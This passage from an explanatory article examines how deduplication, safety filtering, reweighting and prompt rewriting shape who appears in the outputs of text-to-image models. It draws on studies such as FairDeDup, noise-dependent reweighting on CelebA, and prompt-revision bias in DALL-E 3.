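1. The curator writes a list of groups to protect. Slyman and colleagues used 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity.
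2. CLIP turns short captions about each group into an average text embedding, which serves as the group's reference point.
3. Within each cluster, the algorithm tracks how closely the images kept so far match each reference point, on average.
4. At the next set of near-duplicates, it finds the group with the lowest average and keeps the image that best matches that group.

Suppose a cluster shows doctors, and the images kept so far match "woman" less than any other concept. If the next set contains five similar hospital photographs, the algorithm keeps the one closest to "woman". The number of images kept and the range of scenes stay about the same.

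Slyman and colleagues removed half of LAION-400M with SemDeDup and, separately, with FairDeDup, then trained a CLIP model on each result. On ImageNet, both models had the right answer among their first five guesses 89.7% of the time, against 89.9% for a model trained on all the data. They also compared how well the models recognised men and women in the same occupation or role. The largest gap was 30.3 percentage points with the full data, 34.6 with SemDeDup and 29.8 with FairDeDup. But with FairDeDup the average gap between middle-aged and younger people grew from 6.3 points to 7.5.

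They also applied both methods to a smaller dataset with labels for the people in it.

| Minority groups by | Share before pruning | Percentage points lost with SemDeDup | Percentage points lost with FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 32.9% | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Skin tone | 51.3% | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Age | 44.7% | 1.12 | 0.68 |

Each set of minorities lost about one percentage point under SemDeDup. FairDeDup recovered nearly three quarters of the loss for skin tone, but less than two fifths for gender and age. It helps little when clustering puts female and male dancers in different clusters, because it processes each cluster separately. It also uses CLIP to identify members of each group, so any bias in CLIP affects the selection.

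### How much of this reaches the generated images?

Most of these studies stopped before training a generator. The table shows what each one can establish.

| Study | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, on DALL-E 2 | Trained image generators with and without the filter |
| *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* | Trained image generators with and without the filter |
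| Pouget and colleagues | Trained recognition models |
| Slyman and colleagues | Trained recognition models and counted images |
| Hong and colleagues | Counted images that passed a filter |
| Taylor and colleagues | Scored and counted images |
| Xu | Scored altered images |

Both studies with generators found that filters can affect ordinary subjects. In the child-safety experiment, models trained on filtered data drew older people when asked for women or mothers.

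Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in that dataset. They compared how often each gender appeared with particular words in the captions and how strongly existing models linked the two. A linear fit to the data predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This is a correlation, but it makes it more likely that the exclusions found by the audits carry over to generators. It also suggests that curators should count people within each subject, because the share of women among pictures of executives probably matters more for the prompt "a ceo" than their share of the whole dataset.

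The usual quality scores reveal little about such losses. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. Removing the unsafe images did not measurably worsen FID, caption match or predicted human preference. That is a good result for safety filtering, but none of the three scores measures who is missing from the pictures. Friedrich and colleagues also observe that controlled experiments on the makeup of a generator's training data remain rare.

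### What weights can't bring back

Reweighting can't restore a group if the filter removes every image of it. None of the captions in LAION's highest-scoring set mentioned non-binary people, so no weighting of that set could restore them. If a few images of a group remain, reweighting can restore the group's share of the data, but those few images have to represent everyone the filter removed.

In the invented collection, a criterion that favours the dense core keeps 495 portraits and 5 street photographs. Restoring the original 10% share of street photographs takes a weight of 10 for each of them and about 0.91 for each portrait. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted images that would carry about as much information:

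$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}=\frac{500^2}{909}\approx 275.$$

By this measure, the weighted set of 500 is equivalent to about 275 images, and its street scenes still come from only five photographs. A density-based criterion will also have kept the five most ordinary street photographs, so the model would generate streets at the right frequency but with very little variety.

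Large weights can also bring back the memorisation that deduplication prevents, because weighting an image has much the same effect as adding copies of it. In a run of 100 passes, a weight of 10 gives each street photograph as much influence as 1,000 unweighted passes would. A weight of 2 spread over millions of dog photographs carries far less risk. The curator could cap the weights, but a cap of 5 in this example would bring the street share back only to about 5%.

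Kim, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset*, tested reweighting on small diffusion models. They combined a large, skewed set of images with a small set that had the desired mix, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. They then used the classifier's probabilities to weight the images, as in OpenAI's method. The classifier became overconfident, and in an experiment with faces, more than 75% of the skewed set received a weight below 0.01, so the model hardly learned from those images.

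On a skewed version of CIFAR-10 with a very small reference set, plain reweighting gave an FID of 15.8, worse than the 13.0 from training on all the images without weights. The reweighted model overfitted and produced many nearly identical images.

Kim and colleagues' solution is to let the weights depend on the amount of noise. Skewed and unskewed images look more alike as noise increases, so the classifier becomes less certain and more of the images can contribute. Let $r_t(x_t)$ be the ratio of the desired density to the skewed one at noise level $t$. The loss for each noisy image is proportional to

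$$r_t(x_t)\,\big\lVert s_\theta(x_t,t)-\nabla\log p(x_t\mid x_0)-\nabla\log r_t(x_t)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction towards more likely images, a rescaled version of the usual noise prediction. The last term turns that direction away from the skewed distribution and towards the desired one. Using this term together with the new weights lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 to 11.5. Most of the improvement came from the term, since the FID was 11.6 with the term alone and 13.3 with the weights alone.

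The researchers also tried to balance four groups in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The reference set was 5% as large as the main one.

| Source of the faces | Women, other hair | Men, other hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 46.5% | 29.6% | 11.5% | 12.4% | – |
| Model without correction | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 3.55 |
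| Model with plain weights | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 2.43 |
| Model with noise-dependent method | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 2.40 |
| Model trained on the reference set only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 2.82 |

Plain weights worked fairly well here, but the noise-dependent method came closer to four equal groups. Reweighting can therefore correct a moderate imbalance when each group still has many images. It also needed a reference set with the right mix, and a curator who has already deleted the original data may not have one.

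### Choosing the target proportions

Every set of weights implies a target distribution, and the researchers in these studies chose different ones. OpenAI's target was its unfiltered web images, which avoids having to decide what the right mix is but preserves the web's existing overrepresentation of some people. Kim and colleagues chose equal groups, which makes sense for men and women but is harder to justify for hair colour. For the prompt "a ceo", a curator could also target the actual share of women among chief executives, but would have to pick a country and a year.

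By default, DALL-E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young. OpenAI chose to show a more diverse range of people when a prompt didn't specify them, and acknowledged that the result might not match the population of any particular culture or region. It made this change mainly by adjusting how ChatGPT rewrote prompts before they reached the image model.

### Prompt rewriting can look like a data problem

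Prompt rewriting makes it harder to trace a bias in a finished product back to the training images. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They sent each system 8,960 requests for everyday scenes, most of them set in a named country or region. The rewriting added words such as "snow" and "birch" to prompts about Finland, even when the subject was advertising or politics. It also added pyramids and sphinxes to prompts about Egypt.

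To test whether the added words changed the images, the researchers gave original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to SDXL and Flux 2, two image models with no rewriting step. Kangaroos and the outback became typical of the Australian images only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the models produced bindis and curry even from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The main experiment covered only four English-speaking settings, but within those it shows that rewriting can add stereotypes the same image model would otherwise leave out.

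*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports a related pattern for demographic bias, which was higher on average in systems that process prompts with a language model. Many current products do this. According to *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), developers can turn off prompt rewriting in Alibaba's systems, but the language model is always active in Gemini-3-Pro-Image, Nano-Banana-2.1 and GPT-Image-2.5.

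Rewriting prompts can also hide a loss of diversity. If the language model changes "a ceo" to "a woman in her fifties who runs a company" half the time, the pictures will look balanced even if the image model would draw only men from the original prompt. To learn what a filter did, a researcher has to bypass the rewriting and compare models trained with and without the filter, as OpenAI did with GLIDE.
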